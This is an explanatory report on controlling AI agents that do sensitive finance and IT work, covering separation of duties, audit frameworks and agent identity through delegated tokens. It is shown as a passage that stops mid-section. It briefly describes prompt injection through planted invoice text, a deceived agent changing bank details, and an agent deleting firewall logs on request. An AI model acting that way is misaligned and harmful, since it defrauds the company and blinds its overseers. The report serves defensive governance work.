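# AI agents as privileged operators: identity, least privilege, separation of duties and audit

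## Why sensitive work is divided between people, and what changes when an AI agent does it

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, with limited human supervision. An agent told to clear a backlog of unpaid bills might open each bill, look up the supplier in the company's records, write to the supplier about a missing order number and queue the payment. Nobody specifies that sequence of steps beforehand. Companies now give agents this kind of work in finance and in running computer systems. They used to reserve most of it for named employees and for programs that did the same thing every time.

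A person or program that does such work is a privileged operator, meaning that its access lets it change systems, permissions, money or records that others rely on. Examples include a database administrator who can delete customer records and a clerk who can change the bank account into which a company pays a supplier.

Computer systems control operators in three steps. Identification is a claim to be someone, as when a clerk types the user name "m.okafor". Authentication is proof of that claim, such as a password or a code from the clerk's phone. Authorization determines what that identity may do, such as read supplier records but not change them. If an agent logs in with Okafor's password, it passes authentication and receives Okafor's authorization, but the system wrongly records Okafor as the operator. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*,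 a draft paper from the US standards agency NIST, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked industry how each step should work for agents.

Even when all three steps work, someone with proper access can still misuse it or make a mistake. The traditional safeguard is separation of duties (auditors also say segregation of duties), the rule that no single actor can carry out all the steps of a sensitive process.

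### Three clerks and a supplier

Accounts payable is the part of a finance department that pays the company's suppliers. Suppose three people work there. The records clerk maintains the supplier file, including bank details. The invoice clerk enters the bills. The payments clerk checks what is due and releases the money. Real departments often divide the work more finely. The *Finance Index* from Stampli, which sells accounts-payable software, lists five functions, with invoice approval and later bank reconciliation as separate duties. First Reference's *Segregation of duties and accounts payable* even separates printing cheques from handing them out.

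| Duties to keep apart | Fraud open to one person who holds both | Error that a second person can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier bank details and invoice entry | Invent a supplier, with the clerk's own bank account, and bill the company for work nobody did | A duplicate record for an existing supplier under another spelling, through which the company pays one bill twice |
| Invoice entry and payment release | Enter a false or inflated invoice and pay it | A mistyped amount, or the same invoice entered twice |
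| Supplier bank details and payment release | Swap a real supplier's account number for the clerk's own before a payment, then swap it back | A mistyped account number that would send the money to a stranger |

The invented supplier is known as a shell-company scheme, and the swapped account number as an altered-payee scheme. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers 2,402 cases that ACFE members investigated. Billing schemes, which include shell-company schemes, appeared in 21% of the cases, with a median loss of $90,000 and a median of 14 months before detection. Check and payment tampering, which includes altered-payee schemes, appeared in 10% and had a higher median loss of $114,000.

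At Facebook, one employee created and approved fraudulent suppliers and invoices for years, according to IOFM's *Three Vendor Audits Every AP Team Should Be Running*. The Journal of Accountancy's *procurement to pay fraud* describes another shell-company case, in which duties were not divided at an earlier step. If the finance department had vetted new suppliers, it would have found the shell company before the business engaged it.

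None of the three splits stops a stranger who poses as the supplier and asks the records clerk to update the bank details. The clerk makes the change in good faith, the invoice is genuine, and the payment matches the details on file. Catching this fraud takes a separate check, such as phoning the supplier on a number the company already had.

### What the rule takes for granted about the clerks

Separation of duties works only as far as certain things are true of the people in the three chairs.

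The people who share the work have to err independently. Suppose the invoice clerk and the payments clerk each miss one bad invoice in twenty. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss a given bad invoice one time in 400 (1/20 × 1/20). If they tend to miss the same invoices, the second check catches fewer of the first clerk's mistakes. For two checkers who each miss a share *p* of bad invoices, and whose misses have a correlation *r* (0 if unrelated, 1 if they always coincide), the chance that both miss is *p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*). At a correlation of 0.2, this is about one in 83. At 1, it is one in twenty, the same as with a single checker.

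Dividing the work deters fraud only if collusion is difficult and risky. A clerk who wants to steal then needs a partner, and must reveal the plan to a colleague who may report it. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds in the ACFE study, and more than half of those tips came from employees. Even so, 49% of the frauds involved two or more people, so the deterrent is weaker than one might suppose. The median loss was $55,000 for a lone perpetrator, $125,000 for two and $324,000 for three or more, while the median duration was 12 months in every group. This fits the idea that controls limit how much one person can steal, but it may also be that larger thefts need more people. The study covers only frauds that were discovered, so it doesn't measure how many schemes were abandoned because people were afraid to approach a colleague.

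The clerks must also have something to lose. Employers dismissed 68% of the perpetrators and referred 54% of the cases to law enforcement, and 72% of those referrals ended in a conviction. Since 88% of the perpetrators had never been charged with fraud before, they had a reputation to protect as well as a job. The threat is weaker for owners and executives, because employers dismissed only 52% of those they caught.

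Finally, the work has to go slowly enough for someone to check it. A clerk can enter only so many invoices in a day, and a department that pays suppliers once a week has days to review each batch. People also steal fairly slowly. The median billing scheme cost its victim $6,400 a month, so a quarterly review, if it catches the scheme, keeps the loss tolerable.

### The same department with agents in it

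Companies automated accounts payable long before language models. A script might compare each invoice with its purchase order, approve those within 2% of the ordered amount and set the rest aside for a person. It handles the same invoice the same way every time, so the company can test it before relying on it. Separation of duties applies to the people who can change the code or the 2% limit, because they are the ones who could abuse the script.

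*Agentic AI workflows in financial reporting* (2026), by the accounting firm KPMG, gives the example of a single agent that performs a three-way match, comparing an invoice with the purchase order and the record of what was delivered. The agent can work with documents in several formats, guided by business rules that a user supplies as instructions. This flexibility makes its behavior harder to predict. *Putting new COSO GenAI internal controls guidance into practice*, by Steele, Kovesdy and Hittner, describes a shift from rule-based systems with predictable outputs to probabilistic models with variable results. Outsiders also gain a new way to interfere. The text of an invoice enters the model alongside the company's instructions, so a sentence planted in the invoice can steer the agent, an attack called prompt injection.

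In a workflow, one agent directs others. KPMG describes an orchestrator agent that hands matching, research into discrepancies and correspondence with suppliers to specialized agents, then routes the resolved invoice for final approval. KPMG warns that such a workflow can collapse traditionally separate roles into one process, even though on a diagram it looks much like the department with three clerks. *AuthorityLens* (2026), a study of how agent systems distribute authority, distinguishes two effects of adding agents. It can *replicate* authority, so that more of them can each take the sensitive action, or *separate* authority, so that more of them must act together to take it. If three agents can each change bank details, enter invoices and release payments, the system has replicated authority, even if the agents have different job titles.

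If agents hold all three jobs, independence of errors is weakened the most. When the agents run on the same model, a flaw in that model affects both the entry of the invoice and the check on it. Buying the second agent from another company helps less than one would hope. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, put 568 forecasting questions to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and compared their errors. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. By the formula above, two checkers with a correlation of 0.77 both miss about one bad invoice in 26, whereas the two clerks at 0.2 both missed one in 83.

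That calculation is only an illustration, because Spiro measured errors in probability forecasts, not overlooked invoices, and used models from the GPT-4o generation. But better models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors coincide more when the models are individually accurate, and also when they share a developer or a base architecture. An accurate pair will still make fewer mistakes in total, but the second model adds less protection.

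Punishment also fails, at least for the agent itself, which has no salary, savings or reputation to lose. The company can prevent the next bad payment by withdrawing the agent's access or replacing the model, but this seems unlikely to deter the agent as prison deters a clerk. The people around the agent can still be punished. Their position deserves more attention than it would in a department of clerks, because an employee who can rewrite the instructions of all three agents in effect holds all three duties.

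It is uncertain whether the assumption about collusion holds for agents. They lack the usual motives for fraud. In the ACFE study, 39% of the fraudsters lived beyond their means and 29% had financial difficulties. But agents also don't show the usual warning signs, while 84% of the human perpetrators had shown at least one behavioral sign. A more troubling possibility is that agents may not need to conspire. Two copies of one model that read the same misleading instruction are likely to make the same mistake, without a risky conversation that anyone could report. It is also unclear whether an agent that received a suspicious request from another agent would report it as reliably as a human colleague does.

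The assumption about speed doesn't hold for agents by default, but a company can restore it. Agents can process a month's invoices before anyone has looked at the first. KPMG points out that an error in one task can cascade into others, since checking another agent's output may fall outside an agent's own task. The company can still limit how fast money leaves by releasing payments once a day or capping the total. Software can also record every step it takes, which clerks didn't do.

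One part of the rule, the split in permissions, applies unchanged to agents. If the invoice agent's credentials do not permit changes to bank details, it cannot change them, whether it has made a mistake or been deceived by a planted sentence. This requires no assumptions about motives, fear or pace. In New Zealand, the Serious Fraud Office's *Segregation of duties* advises organizations to confirm that nobody can bypass the split "even when pressure or coercion is applied". For an agent, the equivalent test would be a persuasive invoice. The value of the other part of the rule, a check by a second person, depends on what the clerks are like.

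### How much access agents already have

In McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), 40% of respondents at companies with at least $1 billion in revenue were scaling agents in one or more functions, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller companies the share stayed at 22%. Agents were most common in IT, knowledge management and software engineering, so these figures don't show how many agents pay bills. Workflows with several agents are less common. In KPMG's survey for the third quarter of 2026, 25% of organizations were developing or deploying them, up from 6% in the previous two quarters.

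Control over AI agents lags behind the authority they are given. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, 70% of whom said they now let AI take decisions and actions that would have required human approval a year ago. While 84% said they had visibility into how AI systems access data and systems, only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. In a survey by the identity-security company Delinea, 99.7% of IT and security leaders had a formal policy on what data AI may access, but about 51% said their organization checks access against that policy in real time (Campus Technology, *Survey Reveals Data Governance Enforcement Gap for Agentic AI Tools*, 2026). The exact percentages deserve little weight, because Delinea sells products that close such gaps and all these surveys rely on what people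 believe their own organizations do. The drop from 84% to 49% is more informative, because the same respondents gave both answers.

### Administrator, software or something else

So should a company control an agent as it controls a human administrator, as it controls ordinary software, or as something else?

The case for treating an AI agent like a human administrator is that it does similar work. It reads untidy documents, chooses its next step and can be deceived. On this view, it should have its own identity, narrow permissions and someone else to approve its important actions. But some of these controls work because people fear dismissal and exercise independent judgment, and an agent may not do either.

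An AI agent could be treated like software because it has no career or bank account, and a company can test it thousands of times before use and restrict who may change it. But a test on past invoices is weaker evidence of how the agent will handle future ones when its output varies and an invoice can contain instructions to it. Booth and colleagues raised a version of this problem with industry, asking how to establish least privilege, the rule that an actor has only the access its task needs, for an agent whose necessary actions nobody can fully predict at deployment.

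KPMG recommends treating agents as "privileged system actors", with least-privilege access, traceable actions and a way for humans to intervene or shut them down. This could be a third category or a new name for the first two, and the answer may depend on the control. Limiting access to bank details works on an agent much as it does on a clerk, but a second signature is useful only to the extent that the signer, human or not, is independent.

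## What existing control frameworks say about non-human actors

A control framework is a list of safeguards that an organization can adopt and an outsider can check. The main frameworks predate AI agents, but each has some way of dealing with software that logs in and makes changes. The exact wording affects how far a company can apply these provisions to an agent.

The most detailed framework is NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), which practitioners call SP 800-53. Every control has a code. AC-5 belongs to the access control family, and AC-3(2) refines AC-3. Many controls contain blanks for the organization to fill in, such as which commands need two approvers or how often to review accounts. US federal agencies must apply the catalog to their systems, and contracts often require their suppliers to do so too. It is voluntary for everyone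 else.

ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security, is also voluntary. A company that wants certification must consider the 93 controls in the standard's Annex A and justify any that it leaves out. PCI DSS, the payment card industry's standard, binds merchants and processors through their contracts with banks and card networks. For a SOC 2 report, an independent accountant examines a service provider against criteria from the American Institute of CPAs. Many customers require this report, although no law does.

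The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 is the only statute among these frameworks. It requires management at US public companies to assess internal control over financial reporting every year, meaning the processes that keep financial statements reliable. Management must use a recognized framework, and nearly all companies choose the *Internal Control – Integrated Framework* from COSO, a body sponsored by five accounting and finance associations. COSO has no power to make rules, but its framework has much of the statute's force because companies use it to comply.

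| Text | Does it cover software accounts? | Does it presume a person? | What a company must do for an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SP 800-53, AC-2 (account management) | Yes, including system and service accounts | Partly: some triggers for ending access are dismissals and transfers | Name a manager for the account and choose other triggers, such as a new model or a finished task |
| SP 800-53, AC-5 (separation of duties) | Indirectly, through access permissions | Yes: it concerns the "duties of individuals", though the discussion adds "or roles" | List the agent's duties alongside those of the people who configure it |
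| SP 800-53, AC-3(2) (dual authorization) | As the party asking, not as an approver | Yes: two "authorized individuals" approve | Choose the actions that need two approvers, and find two people |
| SP 800-53, AC-6 (least privilege) | Yes | No | Define the task well enough to know what access it needs |
| SP 800-53, IA-9 (service authentication) | Yes, this is its subject | No | Give the agent a credential of its own |
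| SP 800-53, AU-10 (non-repudiation) | Yes, if the software acts for an individual | Partly | Keep proof of what the agent did and for whom |
| ISO/IEC 27001, Annex A | Yes, under identities and access rights | Mostly not | Add agents to the identity register and the access reviews |
| PCI DSS | Yes, by name | Partly, in its rules on interactive login | Limit and review the agent's access, and decide whether its logins count as interactive |
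| SOC 2 access criteria | Yes | Mostly not | Include the agent in the system that the accountant examines |
| Sarbanes-Oxley with COSO's framework | Not by name, but through controls over technology | Yes: officers certify, and personnel carry out the controls | Control the agent's access and configuration wherever it can affect the accounts |

### Software that acts on someone's behalf

SP 800-53 usually treats software as acting for a person. AC-6 limits the access of "users (or processes acting on behalf of users)" to what their assigned tasks require, and AU-10 calls for proof that an individual, or a process acting for one, took a given action. The identification and authentication (IA) family also ties each process to the user it acts for.

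This works well for a script, because Okafor starts it and so its actions are Okafor's. But if an agent answers suppliers' emails overnight, nobody starts each piece of work. The agent might be acting for the head of accounts payable, for the whole department, or for another agent that passed the work along. If a fraudster has steered it with a sentence planted in an invoice, it is in practice working for the fraudster, while the logs show an authorized process acting for the company. The wording still applies to such an agent, but the company has to decide whom the agent acts for, which is obvious with a script.

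Some of the catalog's less familiar provisions fit agents well. AC-6(8) prevents chosen software from running with more privileges than the person using it. NIST includes it because users could otherwise indirectly gain powers that nobody assigned to them. Security specialists call a program misused in this way a confused deputy. One example is a personnel agent that can read everyone's salary and will look one up for any employee who asks. AC-3(3), on mandatory access control, prevents a user or process from granting its privileges to others or changing the access rules, which is a sensible limit on an agent that can create other agents.

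Account management needs more adaptation. AC-2 requires notice to the account's manager when a user leaves or changes jobs. Its triggers don't include a new model or rewritten instructions, though either can change an agent's behavior more than a transfer changes a clerk's. AC-2(12) suggests watching for logins at unusual times or from unusual places. An agent that runs around the clock from a data center has no unusual hours, so a company would have to watch for something else, such as an unusual number of records opened. AC-2(13) is about individuals who pose a high risk, including those "through whom adversaries will cause harm", a description that also closely fits a deceived agent.

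Dual authorization is the hardest control to apply to AI agents. NIST describes it as a protection against insider threats and suggests rotating the duty among people to make collusion harder. Rotating it among copies of one model would achieve very little. The case for letting an agent be one of the two approvers seems weak because it ignores the control's purpose, though a company could point out that the word "individuals" appears in NIST's explanation and not in the requirement itself. NIST kept the two-person rule for people even though it accepts automated reviewers elsewhere in the catalog. AU-10(3), on the chain of custody for information, allows an automated review function that is separate from the function that releases the information.

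An organization can also comply with SP 800-53 without using several of these controls. A companion volume, SP 800-53B, sorts them into baselines for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems. Separation of duties and least privilege are in the moderate and high baselines, and non-repudiation is only in the high one. No baseline includes dual authorization, service authentication, AC-6(8) or AC-3(3), so an agency that wants them for its AI agents has to add them itself.

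### What the other frameworks add

The frameworks overlap a good deal. The Art of Service's *AC-5 Separation of Duties* matches AC-5 to 40 controls in 24 other frameworks, including eight controls in PCI DSS. OSA's *AC-05 Separation Of Duties* matches it to SOC 2 criteria and to two ISO controls, on segregation of duties and on access rights. A company that works out how to separate an agent's duties under one framework can therefore reuse much of that work under others, but any mistake in its reasoning will carry over too.

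ISO's wording is the easiest to apply to agents. Annex A requires organizations to segregate conflicting duties and manage identities over their full life cycle, without specifying whose duties or identities. The accompanying guidance, ISO/IEC 27002, does mention non-human identities and recommends segregated approval and independent, continuing oversight for them, which is close to what one would want for an agent. But ISO's wording is so general that it leaves nearly every detail to the organization.

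PCI DSS is more specific. It applies least privilege to "application and system accounts", its term for service accounts, and requires periodic reviews in which management acknowledges that the access is still appropriate. If a person can log in to such an account directly, management must also approve the use, and every action must be traceable to an individual. These stricter rules may not apply to an agent that operates a website by typing and clicking, because PCI DSS defines interactive login as something an individual does. But sharing an account causes the same problem when the user is software, since it hides who acted. The standard also covers only systems that handle card data or can affect its security, so an agent that pays suppliers by bank transfer may fall outside it.

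SOC 2's criteria include role-based access, with attention to least privilege and segregation of duties, and the accompanying points of focus mention software as well as people. But the accountant examines the system the provider has described, so a clean report gives little assurance about an agent the description omits.

Sarbanes-Oxley does not prohibit agents from making payments. The securities rules that implement it require a company's spending to follow the authorizations of its management and directors, and an authorization can cover a class of payments. Software can do the work, but the chief executive and chief financial officer must still certify the controls.

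### COSO on who configures and who approves

*Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (COSO, February 2026) applies the COSO framework to generative AI and sorts uses of AI into eight types by what the system does. One type, workflow orchestration and autonomous task execution, explicitly concerns agents. COSO's example is an agent that pulls figures from the ledgers, runs reconciliations, assigns follow-up tasks to people and compiles their answers for review.

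Its most useful rule for agents is to separate the ability to configure an AI system from the authority to approve or review its outputs. Suppose a manager sets the confidence threshold above which the invoice agent can enter an invoice without human review, and also reviews what the agent has entered. The manager could lower the threshold, let a fake invoice through and then approve it. If different people held the two powers, the manager would need an accomplice to commit this fraud.

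Scripts already needed a similar separation of duties, but generative AI lets more people change how the system behaves. COSO treats prompts, thresholds, data source connections and model versions as configuration, and calls for version histories and approvals for changes. Someone can now alter a financial control by editing one plain-English sentence in a prompt, and that person may not be listed as an administrator.

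COSO gives the example of a reconciliation agent that posts entries automatically only when its confidence in a match exceeds a validated threshold and the entry triggers no policy exception. All other entries go to a person. Changing the threshold requires approval from more than one party, logged evidence and a sample check afterwards.

The rule is less clear when the reviewer is also an agent, because one manager may write the instructions for both. COSO accepts automated validation of changes only if it is independent, which arguably excludes this arrangement. A company would be safer stating explicitly that nobody may configure both the agent that acts and the agent that checks.

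COSO also warns that agents can themselves create conflicts of duty when they route work. In one of its examples, a system sent internal audit papers to a junior employee for review because someone had tagged that employee's expertise incorrectly, even though no permissions had changed. COSO recommends simulating routing changes before they go live and counting the conflicts that occur.

None of this is binding. COSO presents the document as general information and disclaims liability for it, and the 2013 framework remains what companies assess themselves against. But COSO has organized the advice under that framework's own principles, so a company that ignores it may have some explaining to do. (It also includes a test for when management relies on an AI output, which matters mainly to auditors.)

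### Advice from six national cyber agencies

The Australian Signals Directorate issued *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026) jointly with two US agencies, CISA and the NSA, and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance is advisory, and the agencies accept no liability for it.

The agencies' bluntest recommendation is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. Read literally, this means no agent should release payments or change supplier bank details, however good the controls around it. Yet the agencies also recommend that high-stakes actions require agreement among several agents and approval by a person, which seems somewhat at odds with the first recommendation. The first may be a starting position, because the agencies also favor expanding an agent's access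 in stages and say that their caution holds until security practices and standards mature.

The paper groups the risks into five categories and gives an invented example of each. It does not compare these risks with SP 800-53 control by control, but doing so is a good way to test how much the older controls already cover.

| Risk category | The agencies' example | Closest SP 800-53 controls | What those controls leave open |
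|---|---|---|---|
| Privilege | A procurement agent has wide access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool it uses and approves payments. | AC-6, with the periodic review of privileges in AC-6(7) | The attacker's actions still look legitimate in the logs |
| Design and configuration | A support agent relies on permissions checked at start-up. An attacker takes over a scheduling component and reaches customer accounts, then billing and refunds. | AC-3 and AC-3(8), on enforcing and revoking access | How often to check, which the organization decides |
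| Behavior | An unprivileged employee asks a patching agent to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". It deletes them. | AC-6(8), and AU-9 on protecting logs | Bad choices that use only permissions the agent needs |
| Structural | Agents pass vague subtasks back and forth until the system strains. They then accept one another's invented results, and one picks a malicious tool. | SC-5, on denial of service, for the overload | Whether one agent should believe another |
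| Accountability | Several agents, each with a narrow role, together produce a wrong payment or record. Nobody can tell which step caused it. | AU-10, and AU-12(1) on a system-wide audit trail | Why each agent acted, and which design choice was at fault |

In the first three examples, the organization neglected a control that SP 800-53 already describes. The procurement agent had more access than its task required, and nobody reviewed that access after deployment. The patching agent could delete logs it had no need to touch. The last two examples are different. In the accountability example, each agent stayed within a limited role, but the outcome was still wrong.

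Several of the agencies' recommendations apply old principles to agents. Agents should not be able to alter their own privileges or write to the logs, and any request they make to delete an audit record should wait for human approval. Other recommendations have no real precedent in rules for people. For example, a clerk who is unsure can reasonably be trusted to ask a supervisor, but the agencies want designers or operators, never the agent itself, to decide which actions need human approval. They also want agents to stop and escalate when uncertain, but they don't want the approval requirement to depend on the agent doing so.

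### NIST's unfinished overlays

NIST is developing a series of overlays that adapt SP 800-53 to AI systems. An overlay selects controls for one kind of system, sets some of their parameters and explains how each control applies. NIST published a concept paper for the series in August 2025, and its proposed use cases include single agents and groups of agents.

In a January 2026 outline, NIST (2026) planned an overview followed by four volumes, the last of which, NISTIR 8605D, covers single-agent and multi-agent systems. NIST first aimed to release a public draft on the first use case early in its 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025, but the January outline moved the first drafts to the quarter ending in June 2026. The project page, last updated on October 20, 2026, still lists nothing newer than that outline, which concerns predictive AI, such as models that forecast when a machine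 will fail. As of December 2026, NIST appears to have published no agent overlay, even as a draft. It plans to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources.

The project has a new name. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* explains that an executive order of September 29, 2026 requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". The order changed only the terminology, and documents NIST had already issued keep the old wording.

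The January outline gives some idea of NIST's direction. Its draft text for AC-6 extends least privilege to "non-human identities" and names AI agents as an example. It also suggests unique, unshared identities for components such as the pipelines that train a model. (NIST has a separate project on agent identity.) The series assumes that an organization already applies the moderate baseline, which lacks dual authorization, service authentication and non-repudiation. An organization following NIST's advice will change its practices much more if the agent volume adds those three controls than if it only explains controls already in the baseline.

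The overlays will be optional, and NIST says organizations can use as many or as few of the suggestions as suit them. But voluntary guidance can gain force when others use it to judge what was reasonable. NIST's broader draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), opened for comment that December. In *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, the law firm Crowell & Moring expects that the draft could become a de facto benchmark for regulators and plaintiffs. The same could happen to the overlays and to the six agencies' guidance, especially after a serious failure.

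### Whether the existing controls are enough

One view is that companies already have the controls they need and should apply them. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* takes roughly this position, describing the SP 800-53 controls as a foundation for managing AI risk by methods similar to those used for any other software. The six agencies likewise advise organizations to handle AI security within their existing frameworks, because AI systems are IT systems. The agencies' examples support this view, since three of the five imagined disasters begin with excessive access, stale permissions or unprotected logs. A company that wants safer agents should fix those problems first, and it can do so without a new framework.

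In the same guidance, however, the agencies warn that governance mechanisms for human actors "do not always translate effectively" to autonomous agents, and that the relevant standards are immature. The structural and accountability examples support this view. Applying AC-6 to agents also raises the question Booth and colleagues asked industry about how to set least privilege when nobody can fully predict an agent's actions.

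The disagreement mostly reflects the difference between controlling access and controlling judgment. The frameworks limit access thoroughly, but they have always relied on controls designed for people to address judgment. SP 800-53 has a family of personnel security controls, which includes screening before hiring and sanctions afterwards, and AT-2(3) calls for training staff to recognize attempts to deceive them.

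An agent goes through none of it. Testing can replace some of the screening, and mock attacks, which SP 800-53 includes as CA-8(2), can show how easily a planted instruction deceives the agent. Sanctions have no obvious replacement. So the first view is right about access, and probably about most of the failures companies will have in the near future, given how loosely many of them control agents today. It is much weaker on approval. A company could replace the second clerk with a second agent and still meet the moderate baseline in full, without having to check whether the second agent would notice the first one's mistakes.

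## Giving an agent its own identity

A company has to be able to tell an agent apart from other users of the same systems before it can limit the agent's access or review its work. Companies often skip this step because an agent can start sooner with an existing login.

### Three ways for an agent to log in

Suppose Okafor, the records clerk, asks an agent to work through a backlog of supplier emails. At 14:02 the agent changes the bank account on file for supplier 4471. How much the company can later find out about this change depends on how the agent logged in.

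The agent might use Okafor's login, either with the password or through a browser session Okafor has left open. It might use a service account, a long-standing account that belongs to software and often serves several programs. Or it might have its own identity and act under authority Okafor has delegated to it.

| Arrangement | Entry in the supplier system's log | What nobody could reconstruct from the entry |
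|---|---|---|
| Borrowed login | 14:02, m.okafor, supplier 4471, bank account changed | Whether Okafor or the agent made the change |
| Shared service account | 14:02, svc-procurement, supplier 4471, bank account changed | Which program made the change, and whether a person had asked for the work |
| Own identity with delegated authority | 14:02, supplier-records agent (run 7f3a) for m.okafor, supplier 4471, bank account changed | Why the agent made the change, and whether Okafor wanted it |

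When an agent uses Okafor's login, it is hard for an investigator to tell which of them changed a bank account. If the new account belongs to a thief, Okafor may be blamed for the agent's mistake. Okafor could also have made the change personally and blamed the agent. *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (OpenID Foundation, 2026) calls this kind of credential sharing the most pressing security threat to agent systems. The foundation is a non-profit that maintains login standards used across the internet. Its members report that some insurers let agents decide claims while logged in as human adjusters, and that private equity firms have let assistants read documents and email with a partner's credentials. These are anonymous anecdotes, so they show that the practice has reached sensitive work but not how common it is.

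Letting an agent borrow a person's account also undermines the monitoring for unusual logins that SP 800-53 suggests. If an agent uses Okafor's account day and night, a thief's use of it no longer stands out.

A service account at least keeps Okafor's name off changes that Okafor didn't make. Bradshaw (2026), in *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account*, imagines a procurement agent that a team puts on an existing service account to meet a deadline. The agent changes suppliers' bank details during a routine meant to fix data, and the finance system approves the changes automatically. Investigators then have to work from chat traces, fragments of prompts and tool logs, none of which clearly shows what happened on its own. A service account used only by this agent would have identified the program, but not the person who asked for the work.

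The arrangements also differ in how easily the company can stop the agent. If the agent is using Okafor's login, the company has to change Okafor's password and end Okafor's sessions, which locks Okafor out too. Disabling a shared service account stops every program that uses it, so staff may hesitate to disable it in an emergency. If the agent has its own identity, the company can disable only the agent.

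### From registration to revocation

Setting up a separate identity for an agent takes more work. 1Password, which makes a password manager, points out that "agent identity" covers several problems, including enrolling the agent, gathering evidence about what software is running, and authenticating the agent.

The company first registers the agent, recording what it is for, what access it needs, and which model and instructions it uses. Entrust's *Agentic AI Reference Architecture* recommends a template for each class of agent, so that staff don't have to decide these things each time. Companies already use a standard called SCIM to create and remove employees' accounts across many systems at once, and Booth and colleagues suggest it could do the same for agents.

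The entry also names an accountable owner, who answers for the agent's access and actions. Here this might be the head of accounts payable. The owner need not be the person who requests a task, so Okafor can use the agent without being responsible for its setup. Entrust, which sells identity checks, proposes also verifying the owner with biometrics. This could stop an impostor from registering agents in someone else's name, but a company usually has other ways to confirm who its head of accounts payable is.

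When an agent starts, it needs a credential to prove which agent it is. If the credential is a password stored in a file, anyone who finds the file can use it. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is an open standard that avoids the stored password by having the computing platform confirm the identity of the programs that run on it. In SPIRE, software that implements the standard, a small helper on each machine checks facts about a newly started program, such as which software package it came from and which system account it runs under. If these match the program's registration, the helper gives it a signed certificate containing its name, for example `spiffe://acme/agent/supplier-records`. The certificate typically lasts about an hour, and the helper replaces it automatically. This process establishes which software is running, but it is no evidence of how the language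 model will behave.

The agent now has a name, but Okafor has not given it any authority. OAuth 2.0 is a standard for giving a program limited access to another system without handing over a password. For example, when people let a travel app read their calendar, they log in with the calendar's provider and approve the request. The app then receives a token, which the calendar accepts in place of the password.

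An extension of OAuth called token exchange lets a program trade one token for another. The agent sends the company's authorization server a token showing that Okafor has logged in, together with its own credential. The server checks both, checks that company policy lets this agent act for Okafor, and issues a new token for the supplier system. Decoded, the new token might look like this:

```json
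{
  "iss": "acme-login",
  "sub": "m.okafor",
  "act": { "sub": "spiffe://acme/agent/supplier-records" },
  "run": "7f3a",
  "aud": "supplier-system",
  "scope": "supplier.read supplier.update",
  "iat": 1796133600,
  "exp": 1796133900
}
```

The `sub` (subject) field names the person whose authority the agent is using, and `act` (actor) names the agent. The supplier system can copy both into its log. `iss` names the server that issued the token, `aud` (audience) names the only system that should accept it, and `scope` lists what the agent may do there. The last two fields give the times of issue and expiry, five minutes apart, in seconds since the start of 1970. The company added the `run` field to tell copies of the agent apart. The server signs the whole token, so nobody can alter a field without invalidating the signature.

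Token exchange doesn't guarantee a useful log, however. The standard also allows impersonation, in which the new token names only Okafor and doesn't show the supplier system that an agent was involved. The resulting log is the same as if the agent had borrowed Okafor's login.

The expiry time matters because most tokens work for anyone who holds them. The OpenID Foundation recommends that tokens for most agent operations expire within minutes, yet its members have seen companies store tokens with four-month lifetimes for agents to use. A thief could use one of those for about 35,000 times as long as the token above. A technique called DPoP reduces the danger by tying the token to a cryptographic key, which a thief would also have to steal. On September 15, NIST (2026) finalized its guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse.

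The supplier-records agent might pass part of its work to a sub-agent, for example to look up supplier 4471's registered address. It shouldn't pass on its own token, because the sub-agent has no need to change anything. Instead, the sub-agent obtains a narrower one through another exchange, with these fields changed:

```json
{
  "sub": "m.okafor",
  "act": {
    "sub": "spiffe://acme/agent/address-lookup",
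    "act": { "sub": "spiffe://acme/agent/supplier-records" }
  },
  "scope": "supplier.read"
}
```

The outer `act` identifies the sub-agent currently acting, and the inner one identifies the agent that gave it the work. Under the standard, earlier actors are listed only for information, so a system should base its access decision on Okafor and the current actor only. The standard also leaves narrowing the token's permissions to the authorization server, which could issue an equally broad token if the company has configured it badly. In practice, part of the chain is often lost. The OpenID Foundation describes a request that passes from a person through several agents to an outside service, which may receive only the name of the last agent. The Foundation considers existing token formats unable to represent such chains cleanly.

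Finally, the company can revoke the agent's access by disabling its registration, withdrawing its right to act for Okafor, or stopping a single run. Many systems check a token's signature without checking with the server that the token is still valid, so a revoked token may keep working until it expires. This is tolerable if the token lasts five minutes. Revocation also doesn't reverse what the agent has already done. Supplier 4471's record will still have the wrong bank account, and an agent that has copied the supplier list will still have the copy.

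Some agents work without anyone asking, like the one that answers suppliers' emails overnight. An accurate token for such an agent names the agent itself as the subject, and the register shows who owns it. Naming Okafor in the token instead would be false, even if it made the log look complete.

Organizations have tried similar arrangements. In *Agentic Security & Identity*, the Institute for Ethical AI Alignment & Safety (2026) runs an identity design end to end on a computing cluster with two users, two agents, a tool, a model and a third-party service. A large company would have many more of each, and its older finance systems may not accept such tokens.

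### Who acted, and whether the act was authorized

Suppose that the email about supplier 4471 came from a fraudster, and that Okafor had asked the agent only to correct postal addresses. Every field in the first token would still be accurate, because the agent made the change, was working for Okafor, and had permission to update supplier records. But nobody with authority over the supplier file had decided to change the bank account.

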